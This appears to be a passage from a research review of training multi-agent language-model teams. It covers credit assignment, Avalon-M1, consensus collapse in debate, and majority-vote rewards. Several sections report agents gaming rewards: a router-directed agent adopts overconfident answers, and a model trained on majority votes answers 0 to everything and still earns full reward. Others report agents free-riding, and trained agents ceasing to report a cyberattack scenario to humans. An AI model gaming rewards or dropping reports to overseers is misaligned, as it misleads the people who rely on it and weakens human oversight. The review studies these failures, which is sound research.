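When A and B are both right, winner-take-all gives A a reward of 0.8, even though the team would do just as well without A. This rewards A for getting the router to pick it over B. Suppose B is right 80% of the time and A can write in two styles. A's cautious answers are right 60% of the time, and the router picks them half the time. Its confident answers are right 50% of the time, but the router picks them 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Under winner-take-all, A's average reward is 0.30 for caution and 0.45 for confidence, so A learns to be confident and the team's success rate falls from 70% to 53%. Under shared reward, A would get 0.70 for caution and 0.53 for confidence.

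Ben-Gal and Tong prove that the bias of winner-take-all training comes entirely from the reward an agent takes away from its competitors. In eight toy systems small enough to calculate exactly, agents trained this way achieved about 85% of the possible improvement, compared with 99% for shared reward, and did worse in all eight. Ben-Gal and Tong also looked for the bias in the language models but couldn't distinguish it from chance.

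Removal credit avoids this bias. Like CCPO's subtraction of the solo result, it doesn't change A's average update, so it can help only by making the updates less noisy.

In practice, removal credit can be noisier than shared reward because the answers that the router doesn't pick are never graded. Ben-Gal and Tong estimated how good each answer was by starting with a guess and correcting it whenever the router picked that answer. To make up for answers that the router seldom picks, the correction is divided by the probability of a pick. If that probability is 1%, a single grade can count almost a hundredfold. As the router learned to favor one agent, the noise of the estimated credit rose from 1.9 to 15.4 times that of shared reward. Exact removal credit, which would require grading every answer, had less than half the noise of shared reward. Ben-Gal and Tong also designed a hybrid that avoids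 the division and has about 0.73 times the noise of shared reward.

Ben-Gal and Tong then trained teams of three on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. All three agents ran on the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, each with its own small set of trainable weights. Over seven runs, average accuracy on the test problems rose by 4.6 percentage points with shared reward, 3.4 with removal credit and 3.3 with the hybrid. These differences are well within what chance could produce. In one hybrid run, an agent's accuracy collapsed from 51% to 22%. Before these runs, Ben-Gal and Tong had made four predictions about them, including that the hybrid would beat removal credit, and all four failed.

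### Why nine agents are harder to train than three

The noise in a shared reward matters more in a larger team. Suppose the router picks an agent at random and every agent is right 60% of the time. A team of three then succeeds 73% of the time when B is right and 40% of the time when B is wrong. With nine agents, the gap is smaller, 64% versus 53%, because the router usually picks another agent. For the gap to equal two standard errors, a team of three needs about 16 attempts where B is right and 16 where B is wrong, while a team of nine needs about 155 of each. Tripling the team cuts B's effect on the result to a third, so detecting it takes roughly nine or ten times as many attempts.

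The other two signals depend less on what happens when the router picks someone else. Winner-take-all simply gives B zero. Removal credit subtracts most of the effect of the other agents' answers. Ben-Gal and Tong measured the noise of each signal under a random router, as a fraction of the noise of shared reward. For one of the two roles they tested, the figures were:

| Agents | Winner-take-all | Removal credit |
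|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 9 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

The effect is this steep because only one answer counts. In Jha and colleagues' number task, by contrast, the team needs every agent's number, so each agent's behavior affects the result far more often than one time in four.

For the training test, each team had nine agents. Three were untrained, and the other six formed two groups of three identical copies. Within each group, one copy learned from shared reward, one from winner-take-all and one from removal credit, so all three had the same teammates and the same luck. The router picked an answer at random. This removes the bias of winner-take-all, because no agent can raise its chance of being picked, and keeps the division in removal credit from producing very large values, because every answer has a one-in-nine chance of being picked. To estimate whether an unpicked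 answer was right, the researchers used the share of other answers to the same problem that gave the same number. If the agents agree on a wrong number, the estimate is bad, which adds noise but doesn't bias the average update.

The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, at three learning rates (the size of each training step). An agent counts as collapsed if its accuracy ended more than 5 points below where it started.

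| Learning rate | Shared reward | Winner-take-all | Removal credit | Collapsed with shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | +0.3 | +2.1 | +4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.00001 | +2.8 | +6.5 | +4.9 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.00002 | −11.7 | +2.4 | +8.3 | 4 of 10 |

The copy with removal credit beat the copy with shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. If the two were equally good, a result this strong would occur about once in 13,000 tries.

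Removal credit led shared reward by 8.8 points on average, but about three quarters of that lead came from the highest of the three learning rates, where four copies with shared reward collapsed and none with removal credit did. At the middle rate, the lead was 2 points, which could be chance. When Ben-Gal and Tong compared each signal at its own best rate, removal credit led by 5.5 points, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 20. The main benefit of removal credit, the less noisy signal, was that agents could take bigger training steps without collapsing.

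Winner-take-all also did better than shared reward at all three rates. With a random router, it has no bias and still less noise, but a router that reads the answers would bring the bias back. Removal credit beat winner-take-all in 21 of 30 comparisons, which isn't enough to rule out chance.

Two features of the experiment limit what it implies for other teams. First, it used an update without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. That division rescales every signal to a similar size, which amplifies weak signals, and with it the hybrid signal became 1.9 times as noisy as shared reward. Second, the agents never read each other's answers, so none could do what the solver did in ReMA and go idle because a teammate had already done the work.

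A simpler way to reduce noise is to use more data for each update. Every update in this experiment used a single problem, with four answers from each agent. Noise falls in proportion to the number of problems averaged, so shared reward should match removal credit's noise level if each update covered about eleven problems.

### Training nine agents on one number

Zarov and colleagues at General Reasoning took this route with Avalon-M1 and used no individual credit. A team attempts each task 16 times, and every token that the CEO or a specialist writes in an attempt receives the same advantage. Each update covered 200 tasks at the start of training and up to 900 later, or 3,200 to 14,400 team attempts. The model has 120 billion parameters, with 12 billion active at a time, and it trained on 147 kinds of task.

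A shared reward doesn't by itself give a team a reason to divide the work. If one agent can earn the same reward by working alone for longer, training doesn't reinforce teamwork over working alone. Zarov and colleagues therefore imposed a time limit, which rose from two hours to just over five during training. They also favored tasks that reward partial progress, such as writing a program that has to pass many tests. A team that works in parallel can then earn more before time runs out, but it gets nothing extra for finishing early.

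Two further rules discouraged idleness more directly. A team lost reward if its CEO hired fewer specialists than its budget allowed. In some tasks where a team could lose points, training also ignored attempts that scored zero. Otherwise, a team that did nothing would score higher than one that tried and lost points, and training would reinforce doing nothing. Neither rule checks whether a specialist does any useful work once hired.

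After 200 updates, the average score on 16 held-out benchmarks had risen from 46.3% to 51.8%. This average covers the model working alone as well as in teams of up to two, four and eight specialists, so it measures the benefit of training rather than of teamwork. The trained model scored 3.6 points higher on average with up to eight specialists than alone. The differences between tasks were large:

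| Benchmark | Alone | Up to eight specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs (IMO-ProofBench-Advanced) | 23.8% | 39.0% |
| Professional tasks (JobBench) | 21.4% | 37.0% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Internal) | 19.3% | 28.0% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 48.3% | 41.6% |
| Software repairs (SWE-Bench Pro, hard set) | 27.5% | 23.5% |

Much of the team's gain came from writing more. Zarov and colleagues made a single agent keep working until it had produced as many tokens as the team. This recovered about four fifths of the gain on the benchmarks where the team beat the ordinary single agent. They also had eight agents work separately and let the same model choose among their answers. This method came within a point of the team on average. The team's main advantage was speed. Assuming a fixed writing speed, they estimate that the team took about a third as long as the single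 agent with the same number of tokens, and just over half as long as the eight separate agents.

Training did seem to help the model use its teammates. Two other models, Nemotron 3 Super and Inkling Small, lost 2.7 and 5.2 points on average when they worked as teams in the same system. Zarov and colleagues caution that these models may have struggled with unfamiliar tools rather than with coordination.

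Avalon-M1 is good evidence that a shared reward can train nine agents on tasks lasting hours. Zarov and colleagues didn't train a version with individual credit, so the experiment doesn't show whether that would have worked better or needed fewer attempts. They also didn't train a single agent on the same tasks with the same amount of computation. They say the method needed large batches, and that they don't know whether it would work for hundreds of agents. This fits the nine-agent experiment on GSM8K, where shared reward pointed the agents in the right direction but with much more noise. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much data is needed to average out the noise.

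### Who did the work?

Zarov and colleagues tracked how the agents in Avalon-M1's teams behaved, but didn't measure how much each one contributed. The share of attempts in which one agent reviewed another's work and gave a verdict rose from 40% to 67%, and the share in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to nearly 60%.

Some of the reviews were useful. In a task to design an optical component, one agent reported a design with a score of 0.168. The team's verifier recalculated all 30 test cases and found that the design failed every optical requirement and scored 0.0015. The first agent then found a bug in its own script. Other reviews were wrong. In a chemistry task, an agent correctly identified a four-membered ring, but a reviewer insisted that the ring had three members.

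Offers of help are weaker evidence, because an agent can offer help without giving any. The agents also learned to put a thumbs-up on each other's messages, and these reactions rose from about 0.5 to 8 per attempt. Many only confirmed that an agent had read something. Like C's "Looks good to me", each thumbs-up gets full credit when the team does well.

In software tasks, the work became more concentrated during training. Early on, 71% of teams planned to split the program into parts and give each to a different agent. By the end, 36% did. The share that had one agent write the core of the program while others tested and reviewed it rose from 22% to 49%. The CEO increasingly hired a "Lead Engineer" for the main role. In teams with a lead, the lead made twice as many tool calls that directly produced work as other specialists did. It spent 6.5% of its calls on coordination, compared with 31%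 for the other specialists.

This resembles the lazy-agent problem, but it could equally be a sensible division of labor, and the amount of code written isn't enough to tell which. According to a curve that Zarov and colleagues fitted to their data, eight specialists wrote about 2.3 times as much code as one, and about four times as much in tasks with many possible approaches. But a program with a fixed specification needs only a limited amount of code, and a tester who finds a serious bug may write none. To tell a useful tester from an idle one, the researchers would have to remove agents and see whether the score fell, as SHARP does with its workers.

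### What the agents did when free-riding paid

Avalon-M1's agents shared a reward during training, so they had no incentive to free-ride. Zarov and colleagues also tested the model in games it hadn't trained on, where agents had their own payoffs.

In a public goods game, each player decides how much of its money to put into a common pot. The pot benefits everyone, but each player does better by keeping its own money and benefiting from the others' contributions. Avalon-M1's agents contributed 49% of their money after 50 training updates, 81% after 100 and 31% after 150. By the end of training, they contributed about half. At every stage of training, contributions started high, but in later versions of the model they tended to fall as the game went on. From update 150 onward, 71% of games ended with nobody contributing in the last round, compared with 23% at update 100.

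When the players could punish each other for free-riding, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout training, so the agents were evidently able to cooperate.

The stag hunt tests trust instead. In this version, the hunt succeeded only if at least six of eight players chose the stag, while any player could choose the hare for a smaller, guaranteed payoff. A player who expects enough others to choose the stag does best to join them, so nobody gains by free-riding. Still, the share of agents that chose the stag fell from 98% to 56% over training, and the number of successful hunts fell from 2.97 to 1.47 out of three. In their written reasoning, the agents increasingly mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff, but they didn't become more likely to mention self-interest. They faced the same kind of risk as the agents deciding whether to query in Malenfant's game.

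In a third scenario, the agents came closer to all waiting for someone else to act. Eight agents shared a shelter with too little air, and six could survive if two left. Enough agents left in time in all 270 runs up to update 190. At update 200, two of the 30 runs failed. The group drew lots, most of the agents chosen refused to leave, nobody else volunteered, and the air ran out.

The games show that an agent trained to succeed with its team won't necessarily cooperate when its own payoff is at stake. Training gave it no practice at this, since its interests never differed from its teammates'. But the results don't show that a shared reward teaches agents to free-ride. The model was first tested after 50 updates, so its behavior before reinforcement learning is unknown, and no model was trained to work alone for comparison. Contributions also rose before they fell, and were about the same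 at the end as in the first test.

The agents' reporting of problems to humans also fell persistently in two of three scenarios, although they almost always refused to take part in harmful actions. In one of these scenarios, where agents faced pressure to join a cyberattack, the share of runs with a report fell from 77% to zero. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because training never rewarded agents for reporting to anyone outside the team, but they didn't test that explanation.

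## How often do agents talk each other into a wrong answer?

Agents that share a reward have no incentive to mislead each other, but they can still do so by mistake, as an Avalon-M1 reviewer did when it miscounted the atoms in a chemical ring. Most of the evidence on how often such mistakes persuade other agents comes from debates between models that were not trained together, so it shows the tendencies models have before joint training, not the effects of that training.

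In most of these debates, each agent answers alone, revises its answer over two or three rounds of reading the others' answers and reasoning, and then votes.

Suppose five agents count the ways to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE, the problem that ReMA's planner got wrong. Two notice that both L and E appear twice and answer 1,260. The other three miss one of the repeats and answer 2,520.

| | Answer 1,260 (right) | Answer 2,520 (wrong) |
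|---|---|---|
| Alone | A, B | C, D, E |
| After one round | A | B, C, D, E |
| After two rounds | Nobody | A, B, C, D, E |

In the first round, B reads three explanations that all divide by 2! only once, concludes that it must have divided once too often, and switches. In the second, A is outnumbered four to one and gives in. This is consensus collapse, although a vote before the discussion would also have produced 2,520, by three to two. By discussing the problem, the team lost its chance to correct the mistake and hid the disagreement that would have given a user a reason to check the answer.

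### Collapses and corrections

Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, count only the worse case, in which the majority was right before the discussion and wrong afterwards. They call this a collapse and the reverse a correction. Their teams were three copies of one model, which discussed each question for three rounds. For a team of GLM-4.6 agents on 200 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, the results were:

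| | Right after discussion | Wrong after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 146 | 6 |
| Wrong before | 5 | 43 |

The debate changed whether the team was right on eleven questions, although accuracy only fell from 76.0% to 75.5%.

Li, Liu and Yuen recorded 253 collapses in 6,925 debates. Llama-3.1-8B teams lost 8.5% of their correct majorities and Claude Sonnet 4.5 teams lost 2.2%, although the two models revised their answers about equally often. Teams of one Qwen model lost nearly half of their correct majorities.

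Ignoring the discussion and keeping the first vote would have lowered accuracy by 8.5 percentage points in the 6,525 debates between open models. It would have prevented 251 collapses but lost 804 corrections, so it would be worthwhile only if a collapse were more than 3.2 times as bad as a missed correction.

A more selective rule does better in some teams. It keeps the original answer only when the majority changes in the first round of discussion, which is when 149 of the 253 collapses began. In a separate set of 1,255 debates, this rule prevented 74 collapses and lost 56 corrections. But all 74 prevented collapses came from four models that were especially prone to collapse. For the other models, the rule prevented no collapses and lost seven corrections.

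Teams of different models also collapse. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B debate 4,158 MMLU-Pro questions. The agents initially disagreed on 1,963 of them, and 469 of these disputes (23.9%) ended with all three agreeing on a wrong answer. The rate was 12.1% in math and 34.8% in law. These figures include disputes in which no agent started with the right answer, so consensus collapse in the strict sense was probably less common. In another 117 cases, the agents agreed on a wrong answer from the start, so discussion didn't mislead them. Even so, debate followed by a vote was more accurate than the alternatives Wang and colleagues tried, including a vote without discussion.

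Some published rates are much higher because they count more outcomes as failures. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) reports a "disagreement collapse rate" of 86% for pairs of Llama agents on commonsense questions. That rate includes every debate in which at least one agent starts with the right answer but the pair doesn't end up agreeing on it, even if neither agent changes its answer.

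### When the extra text is the problem

The most dramatic result comes from Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*. They ran teams of ten copies of a small model through three rounds, and in the first round each agent answered alone. They also ran two controls to test whether any change came from the teammates. In self-correction, each agent revised its answer after seeing only its own previous one. In the noise control, each agent read reasoning about unrelated problems. The table gives accuracy on GSM-Hard, which has grade-school math problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard, which has difficult exam questions.

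| | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Debate scored below self-correction every time, though the differences for Llama could be chance.

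In the Ministral debates on GSM-Hard, at least one of the ten agents had the right answer to 53.0% of the problems, but the team answered only 20.7% correctly. An agent that had the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time, usually without joining a majority. Conformity doesn't seem to be the main cause, because the agents agreed with each other less after debating than after self-correction (42.3% against 55.2%) and adopted the most common answer only 26.5% of the time. Unrelated reasoning also lowered accuracy, from 48.3% to 31.3%, about three fifths of the loss under debate. Bertalanič and Fortuna conclude that the additional text disturbed the model's reasoning.

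Part of the loss may simply come from replies being cut off. On GSM-Hard, agents could write at most 350 tokens per turn and had to put the answer after the reasoning. If the reported token counts cover the last round, as their label suggests, Ministral's replies in debate averaged 338 tokens, so many may have hit the limit before reaching an answer. On MMLU-Hard, the researchers raised the limit to 1,024 tokens because Ministral often failed to follow the answer format under the lower limit. Agents abandoned right answers only 14.8% of the time on that benchmark.

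### Deference and the pull of the majority

In other experiments, agents clearly do follow their teammates. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) examined 82 cases in which an agent dropped a right answer after reading a teammate's message. In 77 of them, the agent switched to the teammate's exact wrong answer. An agent that had simply made its own reasoning error would give that same answer much less often.

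One proposed cause is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Developers train models on human ratings of their replies, and people tend to rate agreement highly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes evidence that this training can strengthen some kinds of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 17 models in which such training increased sycophancy, while larger size and training in reasoning made models more resistant. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) suggests that deference to users may generalize to deference to teammates, but offers this as a plausible mechanism rather than a finding.

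The best evidence for social pressure comes from *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026). Four of six models followed their peers more often when votes carried names, although a name adds no information about which option is better. Llama-3.1-8B didn't conform at all in that experiment, yet it lost 8.5% of its correct majorities in the debates of Li, Liu and Yuen. A model's behavior in one setting may therefore be a poor predictor of how readily it gives way in another.

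Agents also change their answers without any pressure from teammates. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions and studied the questions on which the copies disagreed. When asked to reconsider without seeing any other answers, the agents changed theirs 37% of the time. Without this control, researchers would have attributed many of these changes to teammates' influence.

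To isolate the influence of teammates, Hao and colleagues looked at agents that had kept their answer when they reconsidered it alone. After seeing their teammates' answers, 29.3% of these agents adopted one of them. Of these 960 changes, 349 were from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another. About half the agents that were wrong had no teammate with the right answer to copy. Hao and colleagues left these out and compared agents whose own answers had equal support in the team. Wrong agents switched to a right answer almost 9 percentage points more often than right agents switched to a wrong one, so the agents had some ability to recognize a better answer.

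But the number of teammates on each side mattered far more. In a further experiment, the researchers chose the answers that an agent saw from four teammates:

| Teammates with the right answer | Agent's accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 5.6% |
| 1 of 4 | 14.0% |
| 2 of 4 | 61.2% |
| 3 of 4 | 89.2% |

Having one correct teammate against three wrong ones raised accuracy by only 8 points. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) also found that as teams grew from three agents to seven, the share of cases in which a correct minority lost rose from 11.4% to 17.7%, and the share in which it prevailed fell from 7.9% to 2.5%.

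Agents are swayed by a teammate's arguments as well as by how many teammates agree. Hao and colleagues gave agents a wrong answer from a single teammate, with or without a plausible but false explanation. In cases they had picked because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, the explanation raised its adoption of the wrong answer from 64% to 87%. Adoption also rose from 20% to 37% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23% to 54% for Qwen3-Plus. Agents may not weigh such explanations carefully. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) found that agents that changed their answer often gave the same new answer when researchers interrupted them right after they had read their teammates' messages, before they did any reasoning of their own.

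### What happens if agents simply copy each other?

*Debate or Vote* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, discussion neither helps nor harms on average. The simplest case is a team in which each agent copies a randomly chosen member in every round. If two of five agents are right, each agent has a 2-in-5 chance of copying a right answer, so the expected number of right answers stays at two. Chance eventually makes the team unanimous, and so more certain, although the agents have learned nothing. The unanimous answer is right 40% of the time and wrong 60% of the time. If three of the five were right, an immediate majority vote would always succeed, but copying would succeed only 60% of the time.

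Real agents can do better than this if they reconsider when they see disagreement and tend to end up closer to the truth. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, model this with three numbers. An agent that disagrees with the majority hides its own answer with probability c. If it does, it comes to believe the majority's answer with probability a. If it speaks up, the open disagreement moves beliefs towards the right answer at a net rate γ. In each round, a small correct minority is multiplied by

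1 + (1 − c) · γ − c · a

so it grows only if c is below the critical value

c* = γ / (γ + a)

With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the critical value is about 0.55. The minority grows by 16% per round if 40% of dissenters hide their answer, and shrinks by 17% per round if 70% do.

Mansuri and colleagues tested this on nine models with a task that gives each agent different clues. As predicted, teams gained less from discussion the further c was above its critical value. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced hiding and increased the gain, while telling them to value cohesion did the opposite. Turning off the models' reasoning mode also helped, because agents then held on to their own answers more. Reasoning models tended to share the clues that supported their own answer and withhold the others.

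However, the researchers counted an agent as hiding its answer whenever it stated the majority's answer after privately giving a different one a round earlier, so the count would also include any agent that had changed its mind. When the researchers made agents always state their private answer, the gain rose for only one of the four models they tried, GPT-4o-mini. In the other three, private and public answers already agreed, so there was little dissent to uncover.

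### Agreeing on the answer but not on the reasons

Wang and Yang (2026), in *The Consistency Illusion*, give the example of three agents that all recommend atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat. One explains that the drug stimulates the heart's β1 receptors, another that it blocks the M2 receptors, and the third that it inhibits the enzyme that breaks down acetylcholine. Only the second is right, and the third mechanism would slow the heart further. The vote is unanimous and correct, but two of the three agents could go badly wrong if asked which drug to try when atropine fails.

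To see how discussion affects agents' reasoning, Wang and Yang had three agents answer medical questions and debate for one round. They then compared, step by step, the explanations of agents that gave the same answer. On MedThink-Bench, with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of matched steps that contradicted each other fell from 14.4% to 5.4% after the debate. But the agents did not come to share the same reasons, as the steps also became less similar in meaning, falling from 0.801 to 0.769 on a scale where 1 means identical.

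The evidence for this effect is mixed. It was much larger with a Llama model but negligible on MedQA, a simpler multiple-choice test. The fall in contradictions is also uncertain, because the researchers had to leave out the questions on which no two agents agreed after the debate, about 14% of the total. If these missing cases were as bad as possible, contradictions would have risen.

Agreeing on an answer for different reasons isn't always a problem. Wang and Yang examined the 50 correctly answered questions with the least similar explanations on each of two benchmarks. In 23 questions on the first benchmark and 18 on the second, the agents had found different but compatible arguments, which can make an answer more credible. Only two and one, respectively, involved contradictory premises. More worryingly, in 11 and 15, an agent had adopted the majority's answer without giving any reasoning,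 so its vote added to the majority but provided no further evidence.

Wang and Yang then required agents to support each claim with a named medical fact and to say whether they agreed with specific claims by their teammates. This raised the similarity of their explanations to 0.914, but accuracy was 2.4 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. A team can therefore agree on its answer and its reasons and still be wrong.

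### When discussion does more good than harm

Suppose a share p of a team's majorities are right before discussion. Discussion helps if it corrects more wrong majorities than it destroys right ones:

(1 − p) · correction rate > p · collapse rate

The break-even point is p = correction rate / (correction rate + collapse rate). The table applies this formula to three of the teams that Li, Liu and Yuen studied, excluding questions with no initial majority.

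| Team | Collapse rate | Correction rate | Break-even | Right before discussion | Corrections minus collapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6, MMLU-Pro | 3.9% | 10.4% | 73% | 76% | −1 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning effort, MMLU-Pro | 3.1% | 16.0% | 84% | 74% | +35 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, competition math | 6.9% | 27.5% | 80% | 93% | −50 |

The third team was by far the best at correcting its mistakes, but it had few mistakes to correct and many right answers to lose. The same arithmetic applies to individual agents. In the Qwen debates on MMLU-Hard, wrong agents recovered 18.9% of the time and right ones went wrong 12.9% of the time, so Bertalanič and Fortuna blame the vote for losing the gains from debate. But at those rates, debate increases the number of right answers only if fewer than about 59% of agents start out right. The team's accuracy was close to that, at 60.7%, so debate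 may not have produced any gains.

Discussion can also settle questions on which the agents are split. The math team in the third row started without a majority on 207 of its 1,324 problems, and its accuracy rose from 78.3% to 81.4% despite the collapses. This helps explain why studies disagree about whether agents do better discussing a question or reconsidering it alone. Bertalanič and Fortuna found self-correction better, while Hao and colleagues found no difference, with both methods at 77.35%. In 12 comparisons by Li, Liu and Yuen, private revision was 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than debate, mainly because it left more ties. When they gave ties the score expected from a random choice, the gap almost disappeared.

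The case for discussion is stronger when agents know different things. Mansuri and colleagues found large gains on HiddenBench, where every agent holds a private clue that rules out one option. Agents can combine these clues by talking but not by voting. If all the agents have the same information, one of them must find the right answer before the others can adopt it. *When Debate Helps* (2026) reports larger gains when right answers were available at the start but hadn't won the vote. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows mathematically that discussion improves on random copying if agents give more weight to confident teammates and the confident ones are more often right.

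Telling agents to stick to their own answers doesn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Hao and colleagues picked the fifth of agents most likely to adopt a teammate's answer and told them to think independently. Harmful changes of answer fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, and accuracy didn't measurably improve. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) found the same trade-off when a whole group of peers disagreed with a model. Instructions that made the model resist wrong peers also made it reject right ones, because they changed how much it trusted its own answer without helping it judge which answer was correct.

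## Can training teach agents to disagree when they should?

Hao and colleagues found that telling agents in untrained teams to resist their teammates doesn't make them better judges of who is right. Training might, because it can reward an agent both for rejecting a wrong answer and for accepting a right one. But that depends on what the reward measures. If agents earn it by agreeing, or if developers treat the majority's answer as correct, a team that unanimously gives a wrong answer still receives the full reward.

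Suppose three agents, A, B and C, are counting the arrangements of ELLIPSE again. An agreement reward gives 1 to each agent whose answer matches the majority, and a correctness reward gives 1 to each agent whose answer is right. The table shows the advantages of A, B and C, in that order, when training compares their answers with one another, as GRPO does.

| Answers | Advantages with an agreement reward | Advantages with a correctness reward |
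|---|---|---|
| A and B right, C wrong | +0.71, +0.71, −1.41 | +0.71, +0.71, −1.41 |
| A right, B and C make the same mistake | −1.41, +0.71, +0.71 | +1.41, −0.71, −0.71 |
| All three make the same mistake | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The correctness and agreement rewards are identical when the majority is right, but when it is wrong, the agreement reward trains every agent in the wrong direction. Once all three agents make the same mistake, neither reward changes their behavior until one of them happens to give the right answer again. The correctness reward would then strongly reinforce that answer, while the agreement reward would strongly discourage it.

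### When the majority is the answer key

Agreement rewards are attractive because they don't need an answer key. In test-time reinforcement learning, a single model answers the same unlabeled question many times and earns a reward for each answer that matches the most common one. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates how a popular wrong answer can win a growing share of the vote during training. The model produces each answer without seeing the others, so there is no discussion, but the reward is the same one a team would get for agreeing.

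*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this reward drives the probability of the model's likeliest answer towards 1, whether or not the answer is right. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on each of 70 questions. On each of another 30, it is right 30% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. If training pushes the probability of each likeliest answer all the way to 1, average accuracy rises from 51% to 70%, but the model never again gives the right answers it sometimes gave to the 30 harder questions.

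The method can therefore work well on average while making a model consistently wrong on some questions. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) tested the method on seven models and five benchmarks, where it raised accuracy by an average of 20.4 points over the untrained models. The paper's own method, which can sometimes choose a minority answer, raised accuracy by 21.7 points. The extra gain was small on average but reached 7.5 points where the vote was more contestable.

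In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on science questions with a majority reward. By step 846, it was answering 0 to unrelated questions. On a question about preparing a sugar solution, it correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, but then answered 0. It still earned the full reward because all its attempts gave the same answer.

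That is an extreme case, but milder versions may be common. *From the Inside Out* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems from a mathematics competition, once with majority labels and once with the true answers. The model's attempts came to agree with each other much faster with majority labels, and the paper argues that this rapid convergence limited what the model learned. The method's inventors worried less about wrong labels, because a wrong label can still produce mostly accurate rewards. If eight attempts give the wrong answer 10 twice and six other wrong answers once each, the label is 10, and six of the eight attempts correctly get no reward. But this helps only while the mistakes are scattered, and training on the label makes them less scattered.

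*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the same failure and criticizes earlier remedies for ignoring how it develops during training. Most remedies use evidence from outside the vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* uses tools to check the answers. *TRUER* (2026) trains a separate model to correct the rewards, using a limited set of problems with known answers. The training emphasizes problems where the majority was wrong or a minority was right. This method beat the plain majority reward in every configuration tested but fell short of training on the true answers.

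*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) applies the majority reward to agents that do talk to each other. The majority answer at the end of a debate becomes the label, and training makes final responses that match it more likely relative to those that don't.

If the vote is taken after the debate, the label reflects any collapse as well as any corrections. In the untrained GLM-4.6 team that Li, Liu and Yuen studied, corrections and collapses nearly cancelled out, so post-debate labels would have been about as accurate as pre-debate ones. Wherever the team collapsed, training on post-debate labels would reward the agents that gave up the right answer and penalize any that kept it.

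### A verifier that scores every turn

Researchers noticed early on that language models give way easily in debate. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) described untrained models as "relatively 'agreeable'" and found that prompting them to be stubborn led to longer debates and better answers.

Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL2*, used the same debate format to train agents jointly, with a method called MAPoRL. It works as follows:

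1. The agents debate for two or three turns, with their independent first answers counting as turn 1.
2. A verifier, a separate model trained on right and wrong solutions, estimates the probability that each answer is right. Its judgment was correct 91% of the time on GSM8K.
3. Each answer earns a reward that combines its own score with the average score of all the agents' later answers. With two turns and no discounting, a first answer that scores 0.2 but leads to second answers averaging 0.9 earns 0.55.
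4. PPO updates the agents together. They share a base model, but each has its own small set of trainable weights.

(The researchers also describe a simpler reward that counts only the agent's own later answers, and their training settings refer to that version.)

Nothing here rewards agreement as such. A unanimous wrong answer scores badly unless it fools the verifier.

Developers can give an agent a bonus for changing a wrong answer to a right one and an equal penalty for the reverse. The size of the bonus can depend on whether most of the other agents were right, so developers can reward accepting a right majority separately from breaking with a wrong one. They can also reward an agent when the majority moves from wrong to right after reading its answer, with one bonus for agents that were right and another for agents that were wrong but may have said something useful.

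Park and colleagues trained pairs of agents based on Phi-3, a model with 3.4 billion parameters, and tested them in teams of three. They left the first turn untrained, so both teams began with the same 67.7% of answers right. The table shows how individual answers on GSM8K then changed.

| | Untrained, turn 2 | Trained, turn 2 | Untrained, turn 3 | Trained, turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 10.2% | 14.3% | 4.9% | 3.6% |
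| Right to wrong | 9.1% | 2.3% | 9.9% | 2.4% |
| Right afterwards | 68.8% | 79.7% | 63.9% | 80.9% |

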